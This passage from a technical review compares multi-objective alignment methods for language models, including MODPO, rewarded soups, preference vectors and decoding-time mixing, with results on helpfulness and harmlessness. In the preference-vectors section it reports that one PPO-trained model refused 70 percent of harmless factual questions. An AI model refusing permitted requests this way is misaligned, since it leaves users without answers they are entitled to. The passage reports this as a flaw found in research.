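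The methods can disagree sharply when one answer is much worse on one reward. If the gap on the other reward changes from −2 to −10 and w_k stays at 0.8, MODPO's target drops to −12, so the policy avoids the first answer. The loss-weighted target only drops to +3.4, so the policy still favors that answer, because a probability can't fall below zero however bad the answer is. A developer who worries about rare but serious harms would presumably prefer MODPO's behavior. But that advantage depends on the margin reward model estimating such gaps accurately, and comparisons provide little information about their size, since annotators are nearly unanimous at a gap of 5 as well as at 10.

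### The 2023 experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a data set of provocative prompts with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model at six weightings of the two objectives. To measure the results against a known standard, they relabeled the data with two existing reward models and scored the results with the same two.

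MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while multi-objective RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusals are easy to discover through reinforcement learning. MODPO's lead was larger at β = 0.5, but its policies also moved somewhat further from the reference model. MODPO also beat two methods that need less compute, averaging the parameters of two DPO models and training on a weighted sum of DPO losses. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute its advantage over weighted losses to the difficulty of learning from two noisy sets of labels at once.

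In the experiment with the original human labels, GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness and GPT-4 judged harmlessness, with no human evaluation of the responses. MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

The other task was long-form question answering from a given passage, with annotators' overall preference as one objective and relevance, factuality or completeness as the other. MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF on all three pairs and in two tests with three rewards. The reward models that scored these answers were also used in training, so the scores may overstate how well both methods did. Some policies with little weight on overall preference learned to copy passages word for word, which avoids factual errors and omissions but answers the question poorly.

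The saving in computation was clear:

| GPU hours to train one model | Safety | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 13.8 | 34.0 |

MODPO still needs one training run per weighting, so it reduces the compute for each point on the front but not the number of runs. More recently, Lee and colleagues measured 102 GPU hours for eleven runs of multi-objective RLHF on BeaverTails, and 18.5 for training two experts to interpolate. If MODPO's saving over multi-objective RLHF held there, eleven models would take about 30 GPU hours, still more than the two experts, and the gap would widen with a third reward.

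To avoid extra training runs, Tsoi and Dönmez trained MODPO models only at weights in steps of 0.2. For weights in between, they used either the nearest trained model or an average of the adapters from the two neighboring models. Both shortcuts helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the intended weight.

### When the labels conflict

Data sets for different criteria often label the same pairs of responses differently. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a preference conflict as a case where two criteria favor opposite responses, and reports conflicts in 54 percent of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, where people rated responses for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the share was 12 percent with three criteria and 18 percent with five.

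One experiment tested whether conflicts do damage by training both MODPO and averaged DPO models on equal-sized sets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent of the preference pairs conflicted. As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the Pareto fronts fell but covered a wider range of trade-offs. At 90 percent, the averaged models did little better than the model before training.

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to contradictory training signals and describe the two DPO losses on a conflicting pair as exact opposites. The losses do pull in opposite directions, but with equal force only at D = 0, so the description isn't quite right. With one label each way, their weighted sum is lowest at σ(β · D) = w₁, which at β = 0.1 means D = 0 for equal weights and about +14 for w₁ = 0.8. The policy therefore still learns from a conflicting pair which answer to favor at each weighting.

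On this view, the fronts are shorter because two criteria that never conflict give identical labels, so every weighting trains toward roughly the same policy. The experiment also changes what the model can learn, since pairs without conflicts include an answer that is better on both criteria, while conflicting pairs offer only trade-offs. The results therefore support adding pairs without conflicts more than they support removing conflicting ones.

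Adding examples is what Li and colleagues do. Their method, SIPO, has the model write a new response that beats both originals on every criterion:

1. Train one DPO policy per criterion.
2. Generate candidate responses by mixing the policies' next-token predictions at several weightings.
3. Have the mixed policies review each candidate's flaws and rewrite it.
4. Keep a rewrite only if it scores above both original responses by every criterion and by several blends of them, using the trained policies as reward models.
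5. Train each policy further, with the new response preferred to each of the originals.

On BeaverTails, SIPO improved the helpfulness reward by 2.1 points on average and the harmlessness reward by 3.0, and its front lay above those of MODPO, averaged DPO models and weighted DPO losses. Skipping the filter in step 4 hurt performance more than skipping the rewrite in step 3. The filter was still imperfect, since the new responses on BeaverTails were much more harmless than the originals but on average 0.4 points less helpful than the responses that annotators had preferred for helpfulness. SIPO brought no improvement when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs without conflicts.

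In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead drop the conflicting pairs. They score both responses in each pair with every reward model, put the reward gaps on a common scale, and keep the pair only if the gaps mostly favor the same response. Then they train one DPO model per criterion and average the parameters. For a model trained for helpfulness, filtering alone raised harmlessness from −2.56 to 0.12 and lowered helpfulness from 2.37 to 2.10. But stricter filtering again made the front shorter, so the method is better suited to finding a good compromise than to reaching the extremes.

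Dropping every conflicting pair can also waste information. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose which pairs to label, and by which criterion, according to how much they expect each label to change the policy. Conflicting pairs stay eligible, and excluding all of them could worsen the results. With 1,800 labels on helpfulness and harmlessness, a Qwen3.5-9B model reached an average reward of 10.72, compared with 9.37 when labels were chosen at random. With five criteria on HelpSteer, the gain over random choice was negligible (69.55 compared with 69.46).

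Counting conflicts between objectives before training gives some warning of a trade-off, but not a reliable one. In Tsoi and Dönmez's experiments on HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 3 percent of pairs and MODPO improved both at every weighting, while helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77 percent and no weighting improved both. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, conflict rates were only 16 to 19 percent, yet no weighting improved both objectives in any of the three pairings. Much of that failure came from the long, repetitive responses, since both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 once the repetition was under control.

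### Correcting the gradient

A third response to conflicts changes the training step rather than the data. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, which needs no reward models because it starts from weighted DPO losses.

At each step, RACO computes the gradient gᵢ of each DPO loss and their weighted sum g₀. Following g₀ can make one criterion worse when the gradients conflict. An existing technique, conflict-averse gradient descent, looks near g₀ for the direction that most helps the criterion that gains least. It finds mixing proportions p for the gradients and adds a correction along G = p₁g₁ + … + pₙgₙ:

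step direction = −(g₀ + c · ‖g₀‖ · G / ‖G‖)

The number c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction relative to g₀. Chen and colleagues found that the correction often leaned too far toward the criterion with the smaller preference weight, so they cap each pᵢ at wᵢ. With preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and proportions of 0.1 and 0.9, the cap reduces the second proportion to 0.2 and the second criterion's share of the correction from 90 percent to two thirds.

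RACO comes with a proof that any point it converges to is Pareto stationary and is also a stationary point of the weighted loss. Ordinary loss weighting seeks stationary points of the same loss, so RACO can do better only by reaching a better one or reaching one sooner, and it shares loss weighting's insensitivity to very bad answers. The proof covers only exact gradients, while training estimates them from small batches.

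In practice, the choice of method seems to affect the front. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of summaries, using annotators' judgments of quality and shortness as the two criteria, which conflicted on 60 percent of the pairs. Across five weightings, RACO produced the best front on held-out comparisons, ahead of loss weighting and AMoPO, another method without reward models. With 0.8 of the weight on quality, all three methods improved quality on the Llama model, but only RACO also improved conciseness. The cap made the most difference when the weights were this uneven and little when they were equal.

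The safety results on BeaverTails were more mixed. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with those of the two baselines on four Qwen and Gemma models. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53 to 77 percent of the time in each of the eight comparisons. With equal weights, its win rate was just below half in three of the eight. The researchers also tuned c separately for different models, using values from 0.4 to 0.8.

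### MODPO in recent comparisons

Chen and colleagues did not run MODPO, so RACO's results are evidence against loss weighting but don't show how RACO compares with MODPO. Their objection that MODPO requires separate reward models for different weightings is a misreading, because Zhou and colleagues train the margin models once.

Where researchers have run MODPO, it usually lands in the middle. Li and colleagues found it generally better than averaged DPO models and weighted losses, but worse than mixing the predictions of DPO models, and MOPO's authors also reported higher scores than MODPO's on both rewards. Xu and colleagues compared methods on three rewards with LLaMA-2-7B:

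| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 | −1.34 |
| Averaged DPO models | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| MODPO | 2.61 | −1.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Weighted DPO losses | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 | 2.39 |

Loss weighting beats MODPO on the average here, the reverse of Zhou and colleagues' result. (Xu and colleagues print MODPO's average as 0.96, but the three scores they give for it average 0.59.) The average is a poor basis for comparison, because honesty scores vary far more than the other two and largely determine it. On the individual scores, MODPO was much more helpful than the loss-weighted model but less harmless and less honest, so neither dominates the other. VC-Soup beats MODPO on all three. Each method is also represented by only one policy, which gives little evidence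 about whole fronts.

MODPO is still a common baseline among methods that train on preference comparisons. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), for example, uses MODPO's official code. Lee and colleagues and *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) report two of the newest evaluations of methods that produce whole fronts. Both include multi-objective RLHF but leave out MODPO, so how it compares with the latest conditioned policies is unknown.

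## Rewarded soups and the interpolation of parameters

MODPO makes each training run cheaper, but a developer still needs one run for every weighting. Rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only one run for every reward. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start N fine-tuning runs from the same initial model, one for each of the N reward models. The resulting experts have parameters θ₁, …, θ_N.
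2. Choose mixing coefficients λ₁, …, λ_N, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and average the experts number by number: θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N.
3. Generate text with the averaged model.

If a parameter is 0.20 in the helpfulness expert and 0.60 in the harmlessness expert, a mixture that weights the first at 0.75 and the second at 0.25 sets it to 0.30. Changing the mixing coefficients λ takes no further training. To find a good mixture for someone, the developer tries a range of coefficients, scores each averaged model on validation prompts by that person's criteria, and keeps the best. With four rewards, this method takes four training runs, while multi-objective RLHF over a grid of reward weights in steps of 0.1 takes 286 runs.

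For low-rank adapters, averaging the thin matrices B and A separately isn't the same as averaging the products BA. With two experts and equal coefficients, separate averaging gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁), where the last two terms combine one expert's B with the other's A. The formula in step 2 corresponds to averaging the products.

### Why averaging can work at all

A network's output isn't linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b. The settings (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both double the input, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. Averaging works much better when the settings are close together. The average of (2, 1) and (1.8, 1.1) multiplies the input by 1.995, between the original networks' 2 and 1.98.

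Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders, then computed the error at points along the straight line between the trained copies' parameters. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error on this line never rises noticeably above the average of their own errors. When the copies shared only a random starting point, only the smallest network's copies were connected. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Their copies were connected when they also shared the early part of training, which had to cover about 3 percent of training for one small network (ResNet-20) and 20 percent for a larger one (ResNet-50). Fine-tuned language models share all of their pretraining,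 which is probably why averaging them works so often.

Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep only the most accurate version. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the parameters of several versions to get one better model. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times, and the best version reached 80.38 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97 percent. They also tried a greedy recipe, which goes through the versions from best to worst and adds each one to the average only if validation accuracy doesn't fall. This selected five versions, whose average reached 81.03 percent. With a larger model, the same recipe set a record of 90.94 percent.

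The gains were smaller, between 0 and 1.4 points, on four text classification tasks with BERT and T5. Averaging could also fail when fine-tuning used a high learning rate, which moves the models further from their starting point.

Model soups combine models trained on one objective with different settings, whereas rewarded soups combine models trained with the same settings on different rewards. Covering a front requires the different rewards. When Rame and colleagues interpolated between two captioning models trained on the same reward, they got only a small part of the front.

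### The two hypotheses

Rame and colleagues base the method on two working hypotheses. The linear mode connectivity hypothesis extends the earlier idea from one measure of error to several rewards. Write R_k(θ) for the average score on reward k of the policy with parameters θ. The hypothesis is that for every choice of mixing coefficients and every reward k,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_NR_k(θ_N)

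Suppose two experts score like policies A and E in the first section's table, where one gets 8 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness and the other gets the reverse. An equal mixture of the two then has to score at least 4.5 on both. On a plot of the two rewards, the averaged models lie on or above the straight line between the experts.

This is a fairly weak requirement, since picking one of the two experts at random for each request already reaches any point on that line. A mixture can also satisfy the hypothesis and still be a poor choice. For example, policy B, which scores 6 and 5, dominates a mixture that scores 4.5 on both rewards.

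The Pareto optimality hypothesis is much stronger. It holds that for every combination of rewards on the Pareto front, some λ gives an averaged model that achieves it. If so, for any preference weights w, some averaged model maximizes the weighted sum of the rewards. The best λ need not equal w, although setting λ = w came close to the best result in the captioning experiments.

Researchers can check linear mode connectivity directly by scoring the experts and their mixtures. They can't check Pareto optimality directly because the true front is unknown, so Rame and colleagues compare rewarded soups with multi-objective RLHF instead. If the two fronts match, averaging loses little compared with training a separate model for each reward weighting, but both fronts could still be far from the best achievable policies.

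In captioning, Rame and colleagues improved the front by adding a model trained on an equal blend of the two rewards to the mixture. Mixtures of the two experts alone had not reached the best front, so the hypothesis isn't strictly true. In image generation, rewarded soups beat the policies trained on weighted sums, so those policies weren't on the true front either, and comparing against them isn't a strict test of the hypothesis. Rame and colleagues present the method as a step toward Pareto optimality. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately for simplified, quadratic rewards, and they expect worse results when rewards are fully antagonistic.

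### Results from 2023

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, which Rame and colleagues first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They then trained low-rank adapters with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In two tasks, the model summarized news articles or Reddit posts in one sentence, and one reward model scored completeness while another scored factual accuracy. In the captioning task, a different network described photographs. Its rewards were BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of overlap with human captions. BLEU penalizes words that the human captions lack, and ROUGE penalizes omitting words they contain.

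The table gives hypervolumes by Rame and colleagues' measure, in which lower is better:

| Task | Rewarded soups (2 runs) | Multi-objective RLHF (one run per weighting) |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Multi-objective RLHF was about 8 percent better on news, and rewarded soups were about 1 percent better on Reddit posts, a gap that may well be noise. When Rame and colleagues repeated the captioning runs with different random seeds, the fronts shifted somewhat, but linear mode connectivity held each time. It also held for answers to technical questions and for movie reviews. On news summaries and captions, it still held when training was twice as long, which eases the worry that the experts' weights drift too far apart to average.

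Outputs for one article, about vigilante mobs in Malawi that killed suspected vampires, show how the text changes along a front. The completeness expert's output included the killings and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy, and reached the length limit mid-sentence. The accuracy expert's output said only that vigilante violence had caused panic and death. The mixtures' outputs were grammatical and mostly got shorter as λ moved toward accuracy, but some were probably wrong. At λ = 0.7, the mobs arrest suspected vampires, while at λ = 0.9, the authorities make arrests. General measures of text quality changed gradually between the two experts, but they wouldn't detect this kind of error.

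Mixtures of more than two experts also worked. In captioning, an equal average of five experts improved on the initial model on four of five measures, and the initial model had already been optimized for the fifth. Rame and colleagues also averaged four LLaMA experts equally for an assistant task and again got a reasonable compromise. This was an easy test because all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. A single equal mixture also provides no evidence about the rest of the front.

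The main advantage of rewarded soups is that they need fewer training runs. To quantify this, Rame and colleagues imagined users whose preference weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, gave each user the best available policy, and averaged the weighted reward across users. Rewarded soups offered 11 mixtures of two experts. Multi-objective RLHF offered M separately trained policies and needed M to be much larger than 2 to match. The comparison somewhat understates the performance of multi-objective RLHF, because it averages over every selection of M weightings from a grid of 11. A developer training three policies would space the weightings sensibly, which should beat an average selection.

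### Experts for user preferences

A few months after rewarded soups, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the same procedure to preferences that a user might state in *Personalized Soups*. They chose six preferences in three opposed pairs: suitable for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. Picking one from each pair gives eight combinations.

Jang and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to compare responses on one preference at a time. They then trained one expert per preference from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, using PPO and low-rank adapters. For each combination of preferences, they averaged the parameters of the three matching experts. Their main baseline was prompted training, in which a single policy learns all eight combinations from instructions in the prompt.

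The evaluation compared the methods on 50 questions for each combination. A response won if it beat the other response on more of the three preferences than it lost on. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others, ignoring ties.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Prompted training | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Supervised training on preferred responses | 53.0% | 52.2% |
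| Stating the preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Tulu-7B unchanged | 44.0% | 42.4% |

The judges disagreed about which method was best. In direct comparisons with prompted training, personalized soups won 53 percent of the time according to GPT-4 but 44 percent according to the 24 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' judgments probably deserve more weight, because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels. Averaging did produce usable policies for combinations of preferences that no expert model had trained on.

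Jang and colleagues then added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, bringing the number of combinations to 16. They trained only two new experts for personalized soups, but retrained the prompted policy on everything. GPT-4 preferred the soups 59 percent of the time. Jang and colleagues say that the amount of training grows linearly with the number of preferences for their method and exponentially for prompted training. With n opposed pairs there are 2n experts and 2ⁿ combinations, but prompted training is still a single run, and the amount of training grows exponentially only if it has to cover every combination.

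The experiment is also a limited test of averaging experts with conflicting preferences. Opposed experts, such as concise and thorough, are never averaged together, because a user picks only one from each pair. Each preference is either on or off, so the study doesn't show how behavior changes as λ varies.

### Adding and subtracting differences

Rewarded soups can also be written as changes to the initial model. If θ₀ is the initial model and the coefficients sum to 1, then

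λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + λ_N(θ_N − θ₀)

Each difference θᵢ − θ₀ is a task vector, a term from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). In this form, the coefficients need not sum to 1 or be positive. A larger coefficient strengthens a behavior, and a negative one can suppress it. That paper used negative coefficients to reduce toxic text.

According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding task vectors works well only if they change the model in roughly perpendicular directions. Otherwise, they interfere with one another. One remedy is to fine-tune a linear approximation of the network, in which the effects of parameter changes add up exactly. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to helpfulness and verbosity, and reports broader coverage of the trade-offs between them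 than DPO on mixed data, which produces one policy per run.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use differences between opposites. They train four DPO models from one initial model: helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. The unhelpful and harmful models need no new data, because swapping the labels in each comparison is enough. Subtracting each bad model from its good counterpart gives two preference vectors, φ, which they add to the initial model:

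θ = θ₀ + η₁(θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful) + η₂(θ_harmless − θ_harmful)

The coefficients η serve the same purpose as λ but need not sum to 1, and Liang and colleagues set both to 1 by default. They compared the result with a rewarded soup trained by PPO and built a PPO version of their own method. Each cell gives the helpfulness reward, then the harmlessness reward.

| Initial model | Rewarded soup (PPO) | Preference vectors (DPO) | Preference vectors (PPO) |
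|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.46, 4.76 | 1.39, 3.59 | 1.89, 5.48 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.81, 5.57 | 2.00, 3.25 | 2.47, 5.93 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.81, 2.90 | 1.34, 2.47 | 0.32, 3.11 |

With DPO, preference vectors were more helpful than the soup on every model but less harmless, so neither method dominated. In human evaluations, which showed the same trade-off, the DPO version won 78 percent of its comparisons on helpfulness and 52 percent on harmlessness, while the soup won 38 and 59 percent. Training on the 8-billion-parameter model took 4 hours, compared with 31 for the soup, but this mostly reflects the difference between DPO and PPO.

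The PPO version removes that difference in training algorithm, and by these rewards it dominates the soup on all three models. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, it refused 70 percent of harmless factual questions, compared with 19 percent for the soup and 10 percent for the DPO version. A front drawn from the two rewards alone would therefore favor a policy few users would want.

Liang and colleagues argue that the bad models contribute information of their own. Without them, helpfulness on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 2.00 to 1.45 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 1.27. They also found that the changes toward helpful and unhelpful behavior had a cosine similarity of −0.71, whereas exact opposites would have −1. However, subtracting the bad model also makes the step longer. If both changes have the same length, the combined vector is about 1.85 times as long as either, so part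 of the gain may come from moving further in the same direction. Using larger coefficients on the good models alone would test this.

Varying each η between −1 and 1 moved the two rewards smoothly in the expected directions. On the 3-billion-parameter model, adding vectors for honesty and supportive counseling improved both qualities but reduced helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67. All four scores were still above those of the initial model. Liang and colleagues offer no way to choose the coefficients other than trying several on validation data.

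Developers also merge experts when they want only one model. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house model built from three experts, one each for following instructions, calling software functions and general use. Training on all the rewards together had repeatedly made the model worse at following instructions. The developers merged the experts along an arc instead of a straight line, with separate coefficients for different groups of parameters. Researchers who study whole families of policies now use parameter interpolation and preference vectors mainly as baselines. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) report that training the adapters together gives a higher hypervolume than either baseline.

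## Mixing the models' predictions instead of their parameters

Rewarded soups relies on the observation that averaging two experts' parameters gives a sensible compromise between them, which no theory guarantees. The experts' predictions are easier to reason about, because the formula for the best policy ties each expert's probabilities to its reward. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this relationship in multi-objective decoding (MOD). Like rewarded soups, MOD needs one expert per reward, but it keeps the experts separate and combines their next-token predictions while generating text.

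### The product rule

Suppose each expert πᵢ is the exact optimum for its reward rᵢ, and all the experts share the same reference model π₀ and the same β. The formula for the best policy then applies to each of them:

πᵢ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y) / β) / Zᵢ(x)

Now raise each expert's probability to the power wᵢ and multiply the results. The weights sum to 1, so the powers of π₀ combine into a single π₀:

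π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y|x)^wₙ = π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)) / β) / (Z₁(x)^w₁ · … · Zₙ(x)^wₙ)

The denominator is the same for every response, and the rest is the numerator of π_w, the policy that multi-objective RLHF aims for. Therefore

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y|x)^wₙ

The sign ∝ means equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Once the experts are trained, the rule needs no reward models or further training.

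The exponents match the intended reward weights only if the experts share the same β. If the helpfulness expert had β = 0.1 and the harmlessness expert had β = 0.2, equal exponents would weight helpfulness twice as heavily as harmlessness. The experts must also use the same tokenizer, but unlike in rewarded soups, they can differ in size and architecture.

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and gets probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. Multiplying powers of probabilities is therefore the same as taking a weighted sum of logits, with the powers as weights. At each step, MOD runs every expert on the text so far, sums their logits using the preference weights, and uses the result to choose the next token.

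The result can differ sharply from an average of the probabilities. Suppose two experts have equal weights and there are three possible tokens:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Expert 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plain average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Before rescaling, the product is √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24 for A and B and √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.30 for C. C ranks last under the average because averaging is equivalent to picking an expert at random and sampling a token from it, and neither expert gives C its highest probability. C ranks first under the product because both experts give it a moderate probability. With the product, one expert can also nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. If the helpfulness expert gives a token 0.6 and the harmlessness expert gives it 0.001, the average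 is 0.30 but the product is only 0.024 before rescaling.

### Where the rule is only approximate

The derivation covers whole responses, while MOD chooses one token at a time. The two would give the same result if each token's probability reflected how well the experts agree on what follows it, but in MOD it doesn't.

For example, two experts might both give openings A and B equal probability. After B, their probabilities for what comes next are identical. After A, one expert gives the two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the exact rule chooses A 37.5 percent of the time, because the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities is only 0.3 for each continuation of A. MOD uses only the first token's probabilities to choose the opening, so it gives A and B equal probability and can start a sentence that has no good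 compromise ending.

MOD's experiments add another approximation, greedy search, which always takes the top-scoring token. Shi and colleagues prove that if a response has the highest product, no response with at least as high a weighted reward is more likely under the reference model. But greedy search may not find the response with the highest product. It also removes randomness, so MOD gives the same response every time, even where π_w would split its answers between two equally good ones. Shi and colleagues note that they therefore couldn't measure MOD's KL divergence from the reference model. Their reward comparisons don't show whether one method scored higher by moving further from that model.

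Real experts are also imperfect, but a theorem bounds the resulting loss. Let L be the largest error in any expert's log-probability for any response, and let C be a bound on the KL divergence from the reference model to each expert, both as trained and at its optimum. The mixture's penalized total is then at most 2β · e^C · L below the best possible. With C = 1, L = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the loss is at most about 0.05 reward points.

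The factor e^C is unnecessary. If each log-probability is off by at most L, their weighted average is also off by at most L, and rescaling adds at most L more. The bound is therefore 2L, however far the experts have moved. L can still be large, because it bounds the error on every possible response and errors add up over tokens. Errors of 0.01 per token, all in the same direction, give L = 2 for a response of 200 tokens. The theorem also assumes exact sampling of whole responses, so it doesn't cover the token-by-token approximation.

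### Why the penalty matters

The rule works because the KL penalty preserves information about responses that an expert rarely gives. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has four responses, two rewards and no penalty. The first response scores 1 and −1 on the two rewards, and the second scores −1 and 1. Of the third and fourth, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. One expert always gives the first response and the other always gives the second. With equal weights, the best response is the one that scores 0.5 on both rewards, but no method that sees only these experts can reliably find it, because the experts would be the same whether it was the third response or the fourth.

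A KL penalty prevents this because its slope becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero. Every response that the reference model could give therefore keeps some probability, which reflects how the expert's reward ranks it. Shi and colleagues call penalties of this type barrier functions. They prove that without one, any method that relies only on the experts can do arbitrarily badly, including parameter interpolation. Some other divergences, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, are also barrier functions, but each has its own formula in place of the product. Total variation and chi-squared divergence are not barrier functions.

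In practice, an expert's ranking of low-scoring responses is probably unreliable, because the expert gets little training on text it almost never produces. With β = 0.1, if the reference model considers two responses equally likely, the one that scores one point lower becomes about 22,000 times less likely than the other.

### Results against soups and retraining

Shi and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B experts with PPO for two tasks. On Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, MOD's front lay mostly above those of rewarded soups and multi-objective RLHF. On an assistant task, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, MOD beat rewarded soups on all three pairs of rewards but fell behind multi-objective RLHF when balancing harmlessness against humor. In a safety test with DPO experts, MOD generally beat rewarded soups and was slightly worse than MODPO.

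The best-known result comes from combining all three assistant rewards with equal weights. MOD's average score was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for rewarded soups, which the paper reports as a 12.8 percent improvement. The percentage means little because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Adding one point to every score would reduce the improvement to 3.6 percent without changing the gap. MOD was more harmless (0.50 against 0.22) and funnier (0.67 against 0.46) but less helpful (0.15 against 0.49), so neither policy dominated the other.

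Across ten mixed weightings, MOD had the higher weighted score in seven and rewarded soups in three. The published scores also allow a comparison with simply using one of the experts unmixed:

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humor) | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humor) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humor) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
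| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |

The best single expert beats both mixtures in all ten cases, including these four. This is consistent with the theory, since a single expert may score higher by moving further from the reference model. Without measured divergences, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the penalty and how much from MOD's approximations. The mixtures still offer balances between rewards that no single expert does. At equal weights, for instance, the humor expert scores −0.11 for helpfulness, below both mixtures.

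MOD still worked when Shi and colleagues stopped the experts' training early. They used DPO to train three Mistral-7B experts, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and mixed their predictions with equal weights. With the KL penalty, the mixture beat all three experts on each of five quality scores, averaging 59.5 against 59.0 for the best expert and 57.8 for rewarded soups. With two other α-divergence penalties, MOD still beat rewarded soups on average but not the best expert.

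They also mixed models that rewarded soups could not combine: a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general answer quality. With 75 percent of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45 percent of coding problems and scored 44 percent on grade-school mathematics, against 42 and 33 percent for the coding model alone. With equal weights, however, it solved only 22 percent of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. The product rule gives no guarantee for such a mixture because the models don't share a reference model. A developer therefore has to find good weights by trial.

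### The cost of running every expert

MOD trains no more models than rewarded soups, but it has to run every expert for every token it generates. With five rewards, each token takes roughly five times the computation of a single model. Low-rank adapters save memory but not computation. However, changing the mixing weights takes no extra computation, so a developer can set them separately for each request or choose them during generation to favor whichever reward would otherwise be lowest.

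PRISM, the method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), uses one network for all the policies and gives each policy its own trained prefix, a short sequence of numerical inputs. The network processes all the prefixes in one batch, which reduces the delay per token to about that of a single pass, but memory and computation still grow with the number of policies. PRISM also trains an extra policy to imitate answers that fail on any reward, and subtracts that policy's logits from the mixture.

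A more important difference from MOD may be that PRISM generates its training responses with the mixture itself. MOD's experts have to continue text that the mixture wrote, which can differ from anything they saw in training. On science questions with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting, PRISM's overall score exceeded the best competing method's by 17.8 points with one small model, but by only 0.6 points with another. Karouzos and Aletras compared PRISM with their own jointly trained adapters, using four base models on two tasks, and the adapters reached a higher hypervolume each time. Their method mixes the adapters' parameters, so it runs only one network per token.

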